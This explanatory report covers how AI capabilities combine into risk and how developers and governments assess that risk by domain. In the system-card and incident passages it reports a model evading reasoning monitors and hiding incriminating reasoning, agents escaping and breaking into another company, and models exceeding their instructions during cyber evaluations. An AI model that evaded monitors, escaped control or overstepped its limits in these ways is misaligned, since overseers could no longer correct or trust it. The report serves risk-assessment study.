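In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular compared the model with GPT-5.6 Sol in its own tests. Their scores on isolated challenges were fairly close. Sol scored 94% and Astra 100% on simulated network attacks, and 85% and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws. On evasion, which is roughly avoiding defences and detection, they scored 51% and 52%. Irregular nevertheless measured a sharp rise in overall cyber capability. This result and Zero Energy come about as close as any evidence to the pattern in which specialists see modest gains while the whole changes completely.

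A sceptic might reply that combination doesn't explain all of that, because a score can't rise above 100%, and the isolated challenges may have become too easy to show how much better the new model was. Still, as the chain of 32 steps showed, gains near the top of the scale matter more than they seem to.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports many caveats that AISI attached to the result. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards and one of the network's usual protections, which didn't work well with the simulation. The software lacked recent security updates. The network was small, without cloud services, real users or the disorder that builds up in a working company. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, so they could skip the first part of the attack.

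The most important omission is probably that the network had no security team and no AI responding to alarms, only automated protection on its computers. A real intruder may have to stay unnoticed for hours while carrying out every other step, and evasion is the one skill in which Irregular found no progress. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra was unable to attack fully hardened targets successfully. An alert defender could therefore still be what limits an attack, although none of these results measure how effective one would be.

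The test may also have understated what the models can do, since Zorz notes that better scaffolding, a larger budget or a person steering the system might all improve the results. The models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. Nobody had taught the models a route to follow, so success depended on combining several skills in an order the designers had not foreseen.

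A model can meet OpenAI's definition of a "Critical" cyber capability by planning and carrying out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. AISI considers the Zero Energy results consistent with OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet this definition.

### From an instruction and an image to a moving arm

Robots combine capabilities that were once the work of separate fields. A vision-language-action model does this in a single neural network, and Google's RT-2, the 2023 model that moved a cola can to a singer's photograph, is a fairly simple example. It works in a loop:

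1. A camera takes a picture. The model divides it into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers.
2. The model turns the written instruction into lists of numbers too, one for each word or part of a word.
3. A Transformer processes both together, so that the word "can" affects how it treats the patches that show a can.
4. A chatbot would now produce words. RT-2 produces eight whole numbers. One signals whether the job is finished, three give the movement of the hand in space, three give its rotation, and one sets how far the gripper opens.
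5. Ordinary software converts the numbers into motion. RT-2 divides each range of movement into 256 levels. If the hand could move up to 5 cm left or right, for instance, level 0 would mean 5 cm left and level 255 would mean 5 cm right.
6. The robot makes the small movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the loop starts again. The largest version of RT-2 did this one to three times a second.

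Errors need not build up as they do in the simple chain, because the model can correct its last movement each time it receives a new picture. Many newer models produce a short sequence of movements at a time, which makes the motion smoother.

Google trained RT-2 on recordings of robots at work and on images and text from the web. In situations missing from the robot recordings, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for its predecessor, RT-1. The web data contained no robot movements, but it helped the robot choose the right object or understand an unusual request, so the combined system could do errands that neither a captioning program nor a robot controller could do alone.

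However, the web data did not teach RT-2 any new movements. Its physical skills were limited to those in the robot recordings, so it might recognise a knot and know what untying means without being able to untie it. More knowledge of language and images doesn't remove that limit, but practice can help. In November 2025, the company Physical Intelligence reported that letting its robot model learn from its own attempts and from human corrections roughly halved the failure rate on some of its hardest tasks. The same limit matters for RAND's scenario of household robots that become dangerous through a software update. An update can quickly supply knowledge and plans, but it can supply dexterity only if somebody has already trained a model to have it.

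### Novices in a biology laboratory

In biology, by contrast, AI capabilities added up to less than their parts. AI had done well on written tasks for some time. AISI found that models answered open-ended biology questions better than people with doctorates, and that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory procedure, compared with those who had only the internet.

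*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such help carries over to physical work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet without AI or the internet plus the leading models of summer 2025, without the filters that normally block risky biology questions. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone in a laboratory on five tasks, three of which formed the core of the study. The researchers judged the results without knowing who had used AI.

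Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More AI users succeeded at growing cells (69% compared with 55%), but that difference was not statistically significant.

AI looks more helpful when judged by intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them the completion rate was higher in the AI group. These results depend on one another, since nobody can reach a late step without passing the early ones. Even so, AI seems to have helped people start the tasks and get further in them, but not to have helped more of them finish.

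The models' errors were part of the bottleneck. In the DNA assembly task, they often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials. AI users placed their first orders for materials sooner than the others, but their orders were correct about as often. Another part was probably a lack of hand skill, which is hard to learn from text. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any AI model. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, and two fifths of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work.

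The study doesn't establish that AI made no difference. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. So few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

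Participants also did the tasks separately and never had to combine them into one project, obtain the materials or set up a laboratory. A complete project would have had more places to get stuck. However, the models are now more than a year old, and the people using them were beginners with four hours of training. The result is a good reason to distrust forecasts that predict laboratory performance directly from biology quiz scores, but weak evidence about what a skilled person could do with an AI system of late 2026.

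### When every attempt has to succeed

An average success rate can conceal whether a system fails on the same tasks every time or on different ones each time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times each on two sets of tasks, one of general research errands and one of airline customer service. Their measure of consistency for a task with success rate p is

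consistency = (2p − 1)²

A model scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and only 0.64 if it succeeds 90% of the time. The researchers also rephrased instructions, simulated faults in the tools, and asked each model how confident it was.

Over two years of releases, accuracy rose quickly while overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on customer service tasks and hardly at all on research tasks. The models handled broken tools well, but some still did worse when a request was reworded. Their stated confidence came closer to their real success rate, yet on the research tasks they got no better at identifying which of their answers were wrong. This is a problem for any long task, because a second try helps only if the system detects that the first one failed.

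Kapoor and Narayanan, two of the researchers, see AI as a normal technology, and the finding fits their view that organisations will adopt agents slowly. The study covers two sets of tasks, with one scaffold for each. The newest models it tested include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but none from the GPT-6 generation.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence. Researchers at Google wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. They chose the questions partly because it is surprising when a leading model gets them wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When the researchers required consistent success across repeated tries and closely related questions, the average fell to 86%.

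Most of that fall comes from multiplying probabilities. A 3% error rate is high for a system that has to be right repeatedly. Someone who is right 97% of the time will get four unrelated questions all right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴), so there is no need to suppose a hidden weakness that appears only on repetition.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped far less there than on text. Like Bengio and colleagues, Kelly and colleagues call such uneven abilities jagged. Poor visual perception matters little for a program that attacks computers through text commands, but it could ruin almost every task a household robot attempts.

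Models with such lapses could still break into Zero Energy twelve times out of twelve because they had chances to recover from their mistakes. During a 15-hour attack on a simulated network, a model can make hundreds of mistakes, see that something didn't work and try another way. A customer-service agent that refunds the wrong passenger has usually finished the job before anyone notices. Poor reliability therefore slows useful work more than it protects people from misuse. An airline can't accept an agent that fails unpredictably one time in ten, but a criminal whose attack works three times in ten has an 83% chance of at least one success in five independent attempts.

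### Do rising scores point to one general ability?

If a single underlying ability raised all of AI's scores together, assessors would have less reason to fear overlooking a combination of capabilities, because they could use any good test to estimate roughly how well AI would do on the others. The capabilities AI still lacks would also tend to emerge at about the same time.

Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. In *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that a single dimension accounted for about 80% of the variation in several dozen language models' scores on common benchmarks. The pace of progress is also similar across areas. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.7 months for cyber exercises and, using METR's results, 4.2 months for software tasks. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as the leading model at launch in computer use, browsing, software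 engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work, but a launch announcement is weak evidence because a company will feature the tests on which its model did well.

Scores on different tests can be correlated without a single ability behind them. Among schoolchildren of all ages, those with bigger feet tend to have larger vocabularies because they are older. Newer AI models are likewise trained with more computing power, more data and better methods than older ones, so their scores could rise together even if each skill developed separately. A fairer test would compare models of the same age and size, or train a model further in one area and check which other scores changed. RT-2 is a partial example of the second approach, and the benefit extended to its choice of object but not to its movements.

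The number of dimensions also depends on which tests and models researchers include. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they identified as reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling. Neither analysis included robots, long cyberattacks or people working in laboratories.

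For risk assessment, exceptions to the common trend may matter more than the trend itself. Suppose one dimension explains four fifths of the differences among models on ten skills. A model could still be hopeless at one skill while following the trend on the other nine, and if a harmful task needs that skill, the model's overall score will be a poor guide to the danger. The general trend is a better guide to when a model will have most of the skills a harmful task needs than to whether it has all of them. Irregular's flat scores for evasion and the visual errors on Google's exam are both exceptions to the trend.

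### Where the parts have added up

So far, AI's capabilities have combined best in work done entirely on computers, where the system learns within seconds whether something worked and a failed attempt does little harm. The cyber ranges have all of these features. If these features explain the results, capabilities should also combine well in programming and in mathematics with automatic proof-checking. In jobs with slow feedback or irreversible mistakes, AI should perform worse than we would expect from its separate scores.

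Knowledge from language and images has expanded what robots can do, but their hands and eyes still limit them. In the biology trial, good advice did not lead to finished work, at least for beginners using 2025 models. The limit in biology may be less durable, because a person's clumsiness matters only while a person does the work. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate what AI could do when connected to tools that automate laboratory procedures.

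## How developers and governments divide AI risk into domains

Companies and governments mostly sort AI's dangers by the kind of harm, into areas that people in the field call domains. They would ask biosecurity specialists about an AI system that runs laboratory equipment, while other people, often in another organisation, look at hacking. But such a system draws on programming skill and the ability to work for hours without supervision, as well as knowledge of biology.

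### From a list of dangers to a safeguard

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, their rules for testing models for dangerous capabilities and responding to the results. They also promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. As Raman, Madkour and colleagues explain in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the pledge let companies define these thresholds by capability, by estimated risk or by other factors, such as where people use the model. The leading developers built their frameworks mainly around capabilities, which are easier to test than risk but an imperfect substitute for it.

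OpenAI's framework, in the version of April 2025, works roughly like this:

1. The company chooses which areas to track. An area qualifies if severe harm is plausible and measurable, if AI would allow more than older tools did, and if the harm would be too sudden or too permanent to put right afterwards. Three areas qualify: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.
2. It sets two thresholds in each area. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one at the Critical level could open new routes.
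3. It tests each new model and asks experts to interpret the results.
4. It applies safeguards. A High model needs them before release, and a Critical model needs them while it is still in development.

The first step rules out some dangers. A danger that arises from several areas together doesn't qualify if nobody can measure it. Slow damage of the kind Kasirzadeh describes doesn't qualify either, because people have time to repair it, at least in theory.

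The thresholds can be broad. OpenAI rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if it can carry out the kind of novel attack that Zero Energy tested, or if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. Either condition requires several skills, so the threshold already covers combined capabilities, but only within hacking.

In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in GPT-6 Astra, whereas it had rated the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only High. OpenAI acted on that possibility, which is a cautious standard. By the release on 3 September, it had decided that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists the internal measures that followed: stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model, monitoring of everything it did, and an alignment test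 it had to pass before staff could use it. OpenAI paused internal work that didn't yet comply.

### Three ratings for GPT-6.2 Astra

A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model and what it found. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, both released on 17 November, and has separate sections on the three tracked areas. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports the ratings.

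| Area | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Critical | Critical |
| Biology and chemistry | High | High |
| AI self-improvement | High | Below High |

The two models differ only in the last row. But a model that is good at AI research could help someone train another model for hacking. Astra's AI research rating might therefore make its hacking rating more worrying too, but we can't tell from the levels alone.

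OpenAI used to publish an overall rating as well, which was the highest rating a model received in any area. In 2024, it rated GPT-4o borderline medium risk for persuasion and low risk in the other three areas, so the model was medium risk overall. A model rated medium in all four areas would have received the same overall rating. This method did not require anyone to assess how the areas affect each other.

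The threat models for GPT-6.2 follow the same division. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the model's card has a separate threat modelling section for AI self-improvement, as it does for biology and chemistry.

Some tests within a single domain combine skills. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exercise by Sequitur Research that measured how much of a simulated laboratory project Astra could carry out by itself. The model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design a two-stage check of its first results. Another test used 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics, and the model had to predict which hypotheses the experiments would support. The first test is much closer to a whole task than a biology quiz is, but a simulation can't measure the manual skill that real laboratory work requires.

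Some judgements also combine areas. In the September card, OpenAI explains that its framework required safeguards for internal use of GPT-6 Astra because the model combined cyber capabilities with the ability to act autonomously. Autonomy isn't one of the three tracked areas, but it affected what the model's cyber rating required in practice.

In response to Astra's hacking ability, OpenAI added protections that include monitoring the model's written reasoning. OpenAI also found that Astra controls this reasoning better than its predecessor, is less likely to put incriminating information in it, and can sometimes evade the internal monitors when testers ask it to carry out sabotage. The model therefore got better both at hacking and at weakening one of the safeguards against it. The card covers alignment, monitorability and preparedness in separate chapters, so readers have to connect these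 findings themselves.

OpenAI has reasons not to be too alarmed by the evidence of evasion. Most of it comes from tests that instructed the model to evade, and in the alignment tests Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security restrictions. The company also regards the model's own alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an extra layer. Still, judging how much to trust the monitoring of a Critical model requires considering two chapters together.

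### Why institutions divide the work

Specialists find flaws that generalists would miss. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside test of biology alone, which began on 26 October. SecureBio asked several versions of the model for help in evading biosecurity screening, which is meant to stop people from ordering dangerous DNA. An early version, tested without the separate filters around the model, rarely refused. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every time. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the flaw was in a second line of defence, and finding it took people who knew what to ask for. All this happened within three weeks, and testers who had to cover every combination of domains in that time could hardly have tested biology in such depth.

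Testing encourages the same division into domains. A company can rerun a biology benchmark on each new model and compare the scores, but few benchmarks cover a plot that combines domains, such as one that starts with a forged email and ends in a laboratory. A decision is also easier to defend when it is based on a test.

Accountability is another reason to divide risk into domains. If a company has one team for biological risk, everyone knows whom to question when a biological safeguard fails. When three teams share responsibility for a danger equally, all of them can easily neglect it, especially in the weeks before a release.

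Governments also divide AI risks among their departments. The American executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement for companies to give officials access to their most advanced models for 30 days before release. According to the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI* (2026), the officials are meant to use the time to find and address cybersecurity threats. CGTN (2026) reports that the same order directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA to form a clearinghouse for software flaws. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation leads evaluations of models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

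Evaluating the likelihood of loss of control, in which people can no longer manage or stop an AI system, could fall to yet another department. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, mention a Senate bill that would give this task to the Department of Energy. If the bill passed, an AI agent that escaped by hacking would concern at least three parts of the government. MeriTalk reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, favours regulation sector by sector, which would divide the work further.

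Institutions may define the same domain differently. Stix and colleagues found that the International AI Safety Report treats loss of control as a situation with no clear way to regain control, while the European Union's code of practice doesn't necessarily require the loss to be irreversible. An agent that escaped human control for a weekend might therefore count under the code but not under the report. A law that imposes duties has to set limits for each domain, and setting them one domain at a time can leave gaps between domains.

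### What laws and codes ask for

Of the main texts, the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring a combined judgement. Developers who sign it must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They set risk levels separately for each, mostly in terms of capabilities, but they must also determine whether the overall risk is acceptable. The code gives no formula for combining the four risks, so a developer could investigate how they interact or declare the overall risk acceptable because each of the four is.

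California's SB 53, also from 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess these risks.

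That definition doesn't limit the number of capabilities involved, so a threat that combines persuasion with hacking counts if it could cause a large enough incident. But the law lets developers choose their own thresholds, and they can set these separately for each capability. Because the definition requires a single incident, it also excludes many smaller harms that add up. Each developer is responsible for its own models, so no company has to consider what a criminal could do by using its model together with a competitor's.

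New York's RAISE Act resembles California's SB 53. The version the legislature passed in 2025 covered harm to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage, caused through weapons or through crimes that a model commits without meaningful human involvement. Later amendments brought it closer to SB 53. Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, goes further on enforcement by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. Auditors who check a company against its own framework will examine combined risks only if the framework covers them.

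The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary and only two pages long. Despite the title it concerns AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent it from getting into other systems in unintended ways.
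- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

Mascellino's summary mentions no duty to consider the risks in combination. The board committee may still be useful for that, because it sees the reports on every area. But directors might not notice a connection that the specialists had missed, and they would probably need someone to look for connections for them.

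The government's own reviews are harder to judge. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, advocacy groups complained that the framework behind the June executive order was confidential. Without the text, outsiders couldn't check whether officials looking for cyber threats would also consider what else a model might do in combination with them.

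### When no single threshold is crossed

Thresholds for single capabilities usually don't cover models that have some of one capability and some of another. Suppose a harm requires success at two independent tasks, and a company adds safeguards once a model succeeds at either task half the time.

| | Success at A | Success at B | Success at both | Safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 60% | 5% | 3% | Yes |
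| Second model | 45% | 45% | 20% | No |

The second model is almost seven times as likely to complete the harmful task, but only the first triggers the rule. The company could catch the second model by adding a joint threshold, such as A at 40% with B at 40%. It would then need to set a joint threshold for every pair of capabilities that matters, and ten capabilities make 45 pairs. It would also need to justify each threshold with a threat model in which the two capabilities occur together.

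Raman and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, recommend that developers evaluate how capabilities interact and how models interact. Testing one model at a time can understate the danger if people use several, as testing the voice-controlled cart's parts separately did. Raman and colleagues are especially concerned about combinations of large models with smaller, specialised tools, and they warn that a narrow focus on advanced misuse can draw attention away from these risks.

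The group had started with that narrower focus. Its first draft, in November 2024, defined intolerable misuse risks by capability. After workshops and comments, the group added harms that build up as organisations adopt AI in critical areas, such as large-scale discrimination and economic loss, and expanded its definition of intolerable risk to include chains of events and simultaneous failures. The broader definition is less precise. The group expressly avoids drawing red lines, and a company can't write a release checklist from a definition that includes an unwelcome change in society's values.

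Stix and colleagues take a different approach. They leave the composition of capabilities and the thresholds for them outside the scope of their report, because researchers don't yet understand well enough which capabilities lead to a loss of control. Instead they concentrate on three things that people decide:

- The deployment context is the job and the setting, such as writing marketing copy or running a power grid.
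- Affordances include access to the internet or to a company's files.
- Permissions are what the system may do with its affordances.

For each of these, a company can limit the danger without knowing exactly what the system is capable of. It might ask whether an assistant needs internet access at all, what else it could do with that access, and whether a failure could spread to other connected systems. Stix and colleagues worry about a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough capability, resources and permissions to cause a loss of control once something goes wrong. Because this state depends on a combination of factors, one more permission could complete it, as with the office assistant that received the password to a payment system. But limiting what agents can do also makes them less useful to customers, who pay for them largely because they can act without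 asking.

### What separate thresholds have achieved

Supporters of separate thresholds can point out that the thresholds have changed what companies do. In July 2025, according to the *ChatGPT agent System Card*, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry, which activated the safeguards for that level. The product combined a research tool, a web browser and a terminal for running code, and gave users access to outside data such as their Google Drive files. OpenAI assessed the product as a whole and added protections for new risks such as access to the terminal. A threshold in a single domain therefore applied to a system made by combining tools.

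The September 2026 response to GPT-6 Astra is an even clearer example, because it slowed work inside the company and used a lot of computing power. Separate domains also allow narrower restrictions. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms (Anthropic, 2026). The general-use form, Claude Fable 5, has safeguards that block tasks in high-risk domains such as biology and cybersecurity. If Anthropic had known only that the model was dangerous overall, it would have had to restrict all tasks or none.

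Clear thresholds are also easier to enforce. An auditor can check whether a model met a written condition and whether the company applied the safeguard it promised. An overall judgement that the risk is acceptable gives the auditor less to check and gives a company under pressure to release more room to argue. Despite their criticism, Raman and colleagues ask for thresholds that are "good, not perfect".

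Thresholds for single capabilities also limit some combined risks, because a harm that requires several steps can't be more likely than its least likely step. Suppose a harm requires two tasks, and a company adds safeguards when a model reaches a 50% success rate on either one. A model below both thresholds would complete the harm less than half the time, or less than a quarter of the time if the tasks are independent. Lowering the thresholds to 30% reduces those limits to 30% and 9%. This is one way to apply the margins of safety that Raman and colleagues recommend.

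Low thresholds stop protecting against a harm when many routes lead to it. If safeguards begin at a 5% chance of success, and a model has a 4% chance on each of twenty independent routes, it never triggers them, but the chance that at least one route works is 56%. Low thresholds also do little against a synergy that nobody has tested. And each time a threshold is lowered, honest biologists and programmers get more refusals.

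Anthropic's February 2026 policy puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk, according to *Section 2*, a third-party summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card. Each system card still covers a new model, but the company's risk reports cover all of its models. If a new model is significantly more capable, Anthropic has to discuss how it affects the previous risk report. The risk reports are a natural place to assess what several models could do together, but outsiders will find the new rules harder to check.

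### Two possible cases of a missed combination

Blaming a failure on separate assessment requires evidence that assessors judged the parts roughly correctly but didn't foresee what the parts would do together. Two episodes from 2026 come close to this standard but don't clearly meet it.

The first is the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by OpenAI's escaped agents. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), who regard advanced AI as a threat to human survival, date the first escapes to May and the attacks on other companies to July. OpenAI disclosed the affair at the end of July, and more serious details followed in August. The agents needed skill at hacking, the ability to keep going without instructions and a way onto the internet, so this was certainly a combined danger. OpenAI responded with strict controls on training and evaluation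 to fix vulnerabilities the incident had exposed. But an insecure test environment would have let the agents out however the company had organised its ratings. The late disclosure is serious in itself, though it shows only when the public learned of the danger, and OpenAI may have recognised it earlier.

In the second case, Anthropic changed its rating of alignment risk, the risk that a model causes catastrophic harm by acting against its developer's intentions. In June 2026 it rated this risk "very low" for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It raised the rating to "low" for their successors, Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, which had thus produced evidence about alignment as well.

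Anthropic may have been slow to recognise that a model's readiness to go beyond its instructions matters more if the model can also hack, and its earlier rating may have underestimated the risk as a result. It is equally possible that the system worked, since the people who rate alignment learned what the cyber tests had found and changed their minds within about two months. To decide between these readings, outsiders would need to know when Anthropic's cyber testers first saw the behaviour and when they told their colleagues.

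## Methods for assessing capabilities in combination

An assessor who wanted to test every combination of ten capabilities would face 45 pairs, 120 triples and so on up to all ten together, which makes 1,013 combinations of two or more. For n capabilities the number is

2ⁿ − n − 1

because each capability can be in or out, and the count omits the empty set and the n capabilities on their own. Every extra capability roughly doubles the total. Even this understates the work, since capabilities come in degrees, and two that are harmless together at today's level may not be harmless next year.

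Nobody can test every combination of capabilities, so any practical method has to leave most of them out. The methods differ mainly in how they choose which combinations to test.

### Going through the pairs

In probabilistic risk assessment, analysts work through the sequences of events that could lead to an accident and estimate how likely and how severe each would be. The method became prominent during the Apollo space programme, and nuclear engineers use it to estimate the chance of damage to a reactor core. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) reworks it for general-purpose models. The main difficulty is that a neural network, unlike a power station, can't be divided into parts with known failure rates. The paper therefore divides an AI system into "aspects": its capabilities, its knowledge of high-risk fields such as biology, its affordances,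 and the areas of life in which it could do harm.

The assessors fill in a spreadsheet, roughly as follows:

1. They record what the system is, where people will use it and what safeguards it has.
2. They take one aspect at a time and ask what harm would become possible if it reached the highest plausible level for this system while everything else stayed the same.
3. They look for harm from competence, where the system succeeds at something people don't want, and from incompetence, where it fails at something they do want.
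4. They write out each scenario step by step and rate its severity on a six-level scale and its likelihood on a nine-level scale. The top likelihood level runs from even odds to one in ten, and the bottom one covers anything rarer than one in a trillion.
5. In the deeper versions of the assessment, they also go through the aspects in pairs.
6. The spreadsheet converts the two ratings for each scenario into a risk level from 0 to 9 and shows the highest level in each group of aspects.

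Step 2 already deals with combinations to some extent, because the assessors imagine the improved capability alongside the system's other capabilities. In effect, they are looking for the last capability missing from a dangerous combination before the system acquires it.

For each pair in step 5, they consider whether the two aspects together could cause harm in a way that neither could alone, increase an existing risk, or change its character. The published list has ten broad groups of aspects, which make 45 pairs, and 61 individual aspects, which make 1,830. At an hour per pair, assessing the groups would take a little over a working week, and assessing the individual aspects would take about a working year.

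The 61 aspects also make 35,990 triples, and Wisakanto and colleagues don't suggest going through those. Their example of a dangerous triple is advanced logical reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity, and privileged (administrator-level) access to a computer system. They argue that the three together could support sophisticated attack planning, but no two of them would. An AI system with the knowledge and access but weak reasoning might spot a flaw and not see how to build on it. One with strong reasoning and access but little knowledge of cybersecurity might not recognise the flaw. The argument is less convincing for a system with reasoning and knowledge but no access, which could still plan an attack for a person who has access.

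For triples, they advise assessors to start from known threats and ones people can imagine. The gap this leaves may be smaller than it seems, because a search through the pairs misses a triple entirely only if all three of its pairs look harmless. Few assessors would consider a system with both cybersecurity knowledge and privileged access harmless, so the main concern is triples made up of ordinary capabilities.

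### A robot that takes spoken orders

A hypothetical warehouse robot can understand speech, move and lift parcels, edit the stock records, and open the loading doors. These four capabilities form six pairs.

| Pair | What the combination adds |
|---|---|
| Speech and movement | Anyone within earshot can send the robot somewhere, and a misheard order can send it across a walkway |
| Speech and stock records | A visitor can change a record by talking |
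| Speech and doors | A visitor can open a door by talking |
| Movement and stock records | If the robot makes a wrong entry, it goes to the wrong shelf next time |
| Movement and doors | The robot can carry goods out of the building |
| Stock records and doors | Nothing worth a scenario |

The pairs suggest a theft that needs more than two aspects. A stranger in the yard calls out an order, and the robot opens a door and brings out a parcel. Suppose the assessors put the chance that a stranger tries this within a year at 0.5, the chance that the robot obeys at 0.4, and the chance that the stranger gets away at 0.5. The chance of a theft is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1.

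Access to the stock records doesn't change that probability, but it increases the loss. If the thief can also tell the robot to mark the parcel as shipped, nobody notices, and the thefts can go on for months. An assessor who looked only at the probability would conclude that the stock records don't matter.

Some of these estimates are much better founded than others. The warehouse could test how often the robot obeys strangers by having forty of them shout at it, but it has no comparable way to find out how many strangers will try. Wisakanto and colleagues give a similar example for AI models. If testers got past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, an assessor could use that as partial evidence for one step in a scenario, but the other steps might rest on judgement alone. In their own comparison of nine assessment methods, theirs is the only one rated high for covering threats to society,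 but it is rated low for enforcing objectivity.

Two of the scoring rules also call for some caution. The summary shows only the highest risk level in each group, so thirty independent scenarios with a 1% chance each look the same as one such scenario, although the chance that at least one of the thirty happens is 26%. When team members still disagree after comparing their reasons, the team records the highest estimate, which guards against complacency but means that larger teams will tend to report larger risks. Readers of the full scenario log can correct for the first problem, but not easily for the second.

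A thorough assessment takes experts from many fields, a lot of time, and access to the system's internals, which companies often don't give outsiders.

### Tracing the path to a harm

Assessors can avoid examining most combinations of capabilities by starting with a particular harm and considering only the capabilities that could lead to it. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, argues that most descriptions of extinction risk from AI are vague and don't explain how today's systems could lead to it. The paper covers six catastrophic risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict.

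For each risk, Chin names a hazard, an event and a consequence, then draws a flowchart of an example scenario, including the other conditions it needs. For weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of a dangerous agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin calls the capability a hazard, or potential source of harm, because researchers could also use it to develop medicines. Most of the useful detail is between the hazard and the event, where each arrow marks a point at which somebody could intervene.

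Chin took pathway modelling from Wisakanto and colleagues, who trace paths between capabilities and harms in both directions. Working forward, an assessor might go from advanced reasoning to the exploitation of a software flaw, and from there to a failure of vital infrastructure. Working backward, the assessor might start with mass manipulation, note that it requires detailed psychological modelling, and trace that to strong reasoning combined with knowledge of human behaviour. The backward direction seems better for finding combinations, because the assessor has to list everything the harm requires, while someone who works forward from a single capability can easily overlook what else has to be present.

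In the robot example, an assessor working backward starts with a parcel missing from the building. The parcel has to leave the shelf, get through a door and not be missed for a while. From those conditions, the assessor can get to movement, doors and stock records within minutes, without going through six pairs of capabilities. But an assessor who started from theft would not have thought about the walkway.

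Chin also describes the risks along seven dimensions, such as whether the harm is intentional, whether it involves one AI system or several, and whether its causes form a simple chain or a web with feedback. The weapons scenario is a simple chain involving one system. Flowcharts suit such cases, but are less suited to Kasirzadeh's accumulating harms, whose effects keep changing their causes. For risks with feedback, Chin recommends techniques such as Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, which engineers use to study how people or machines could lose control of a process, rather than to trace a chain of failures.

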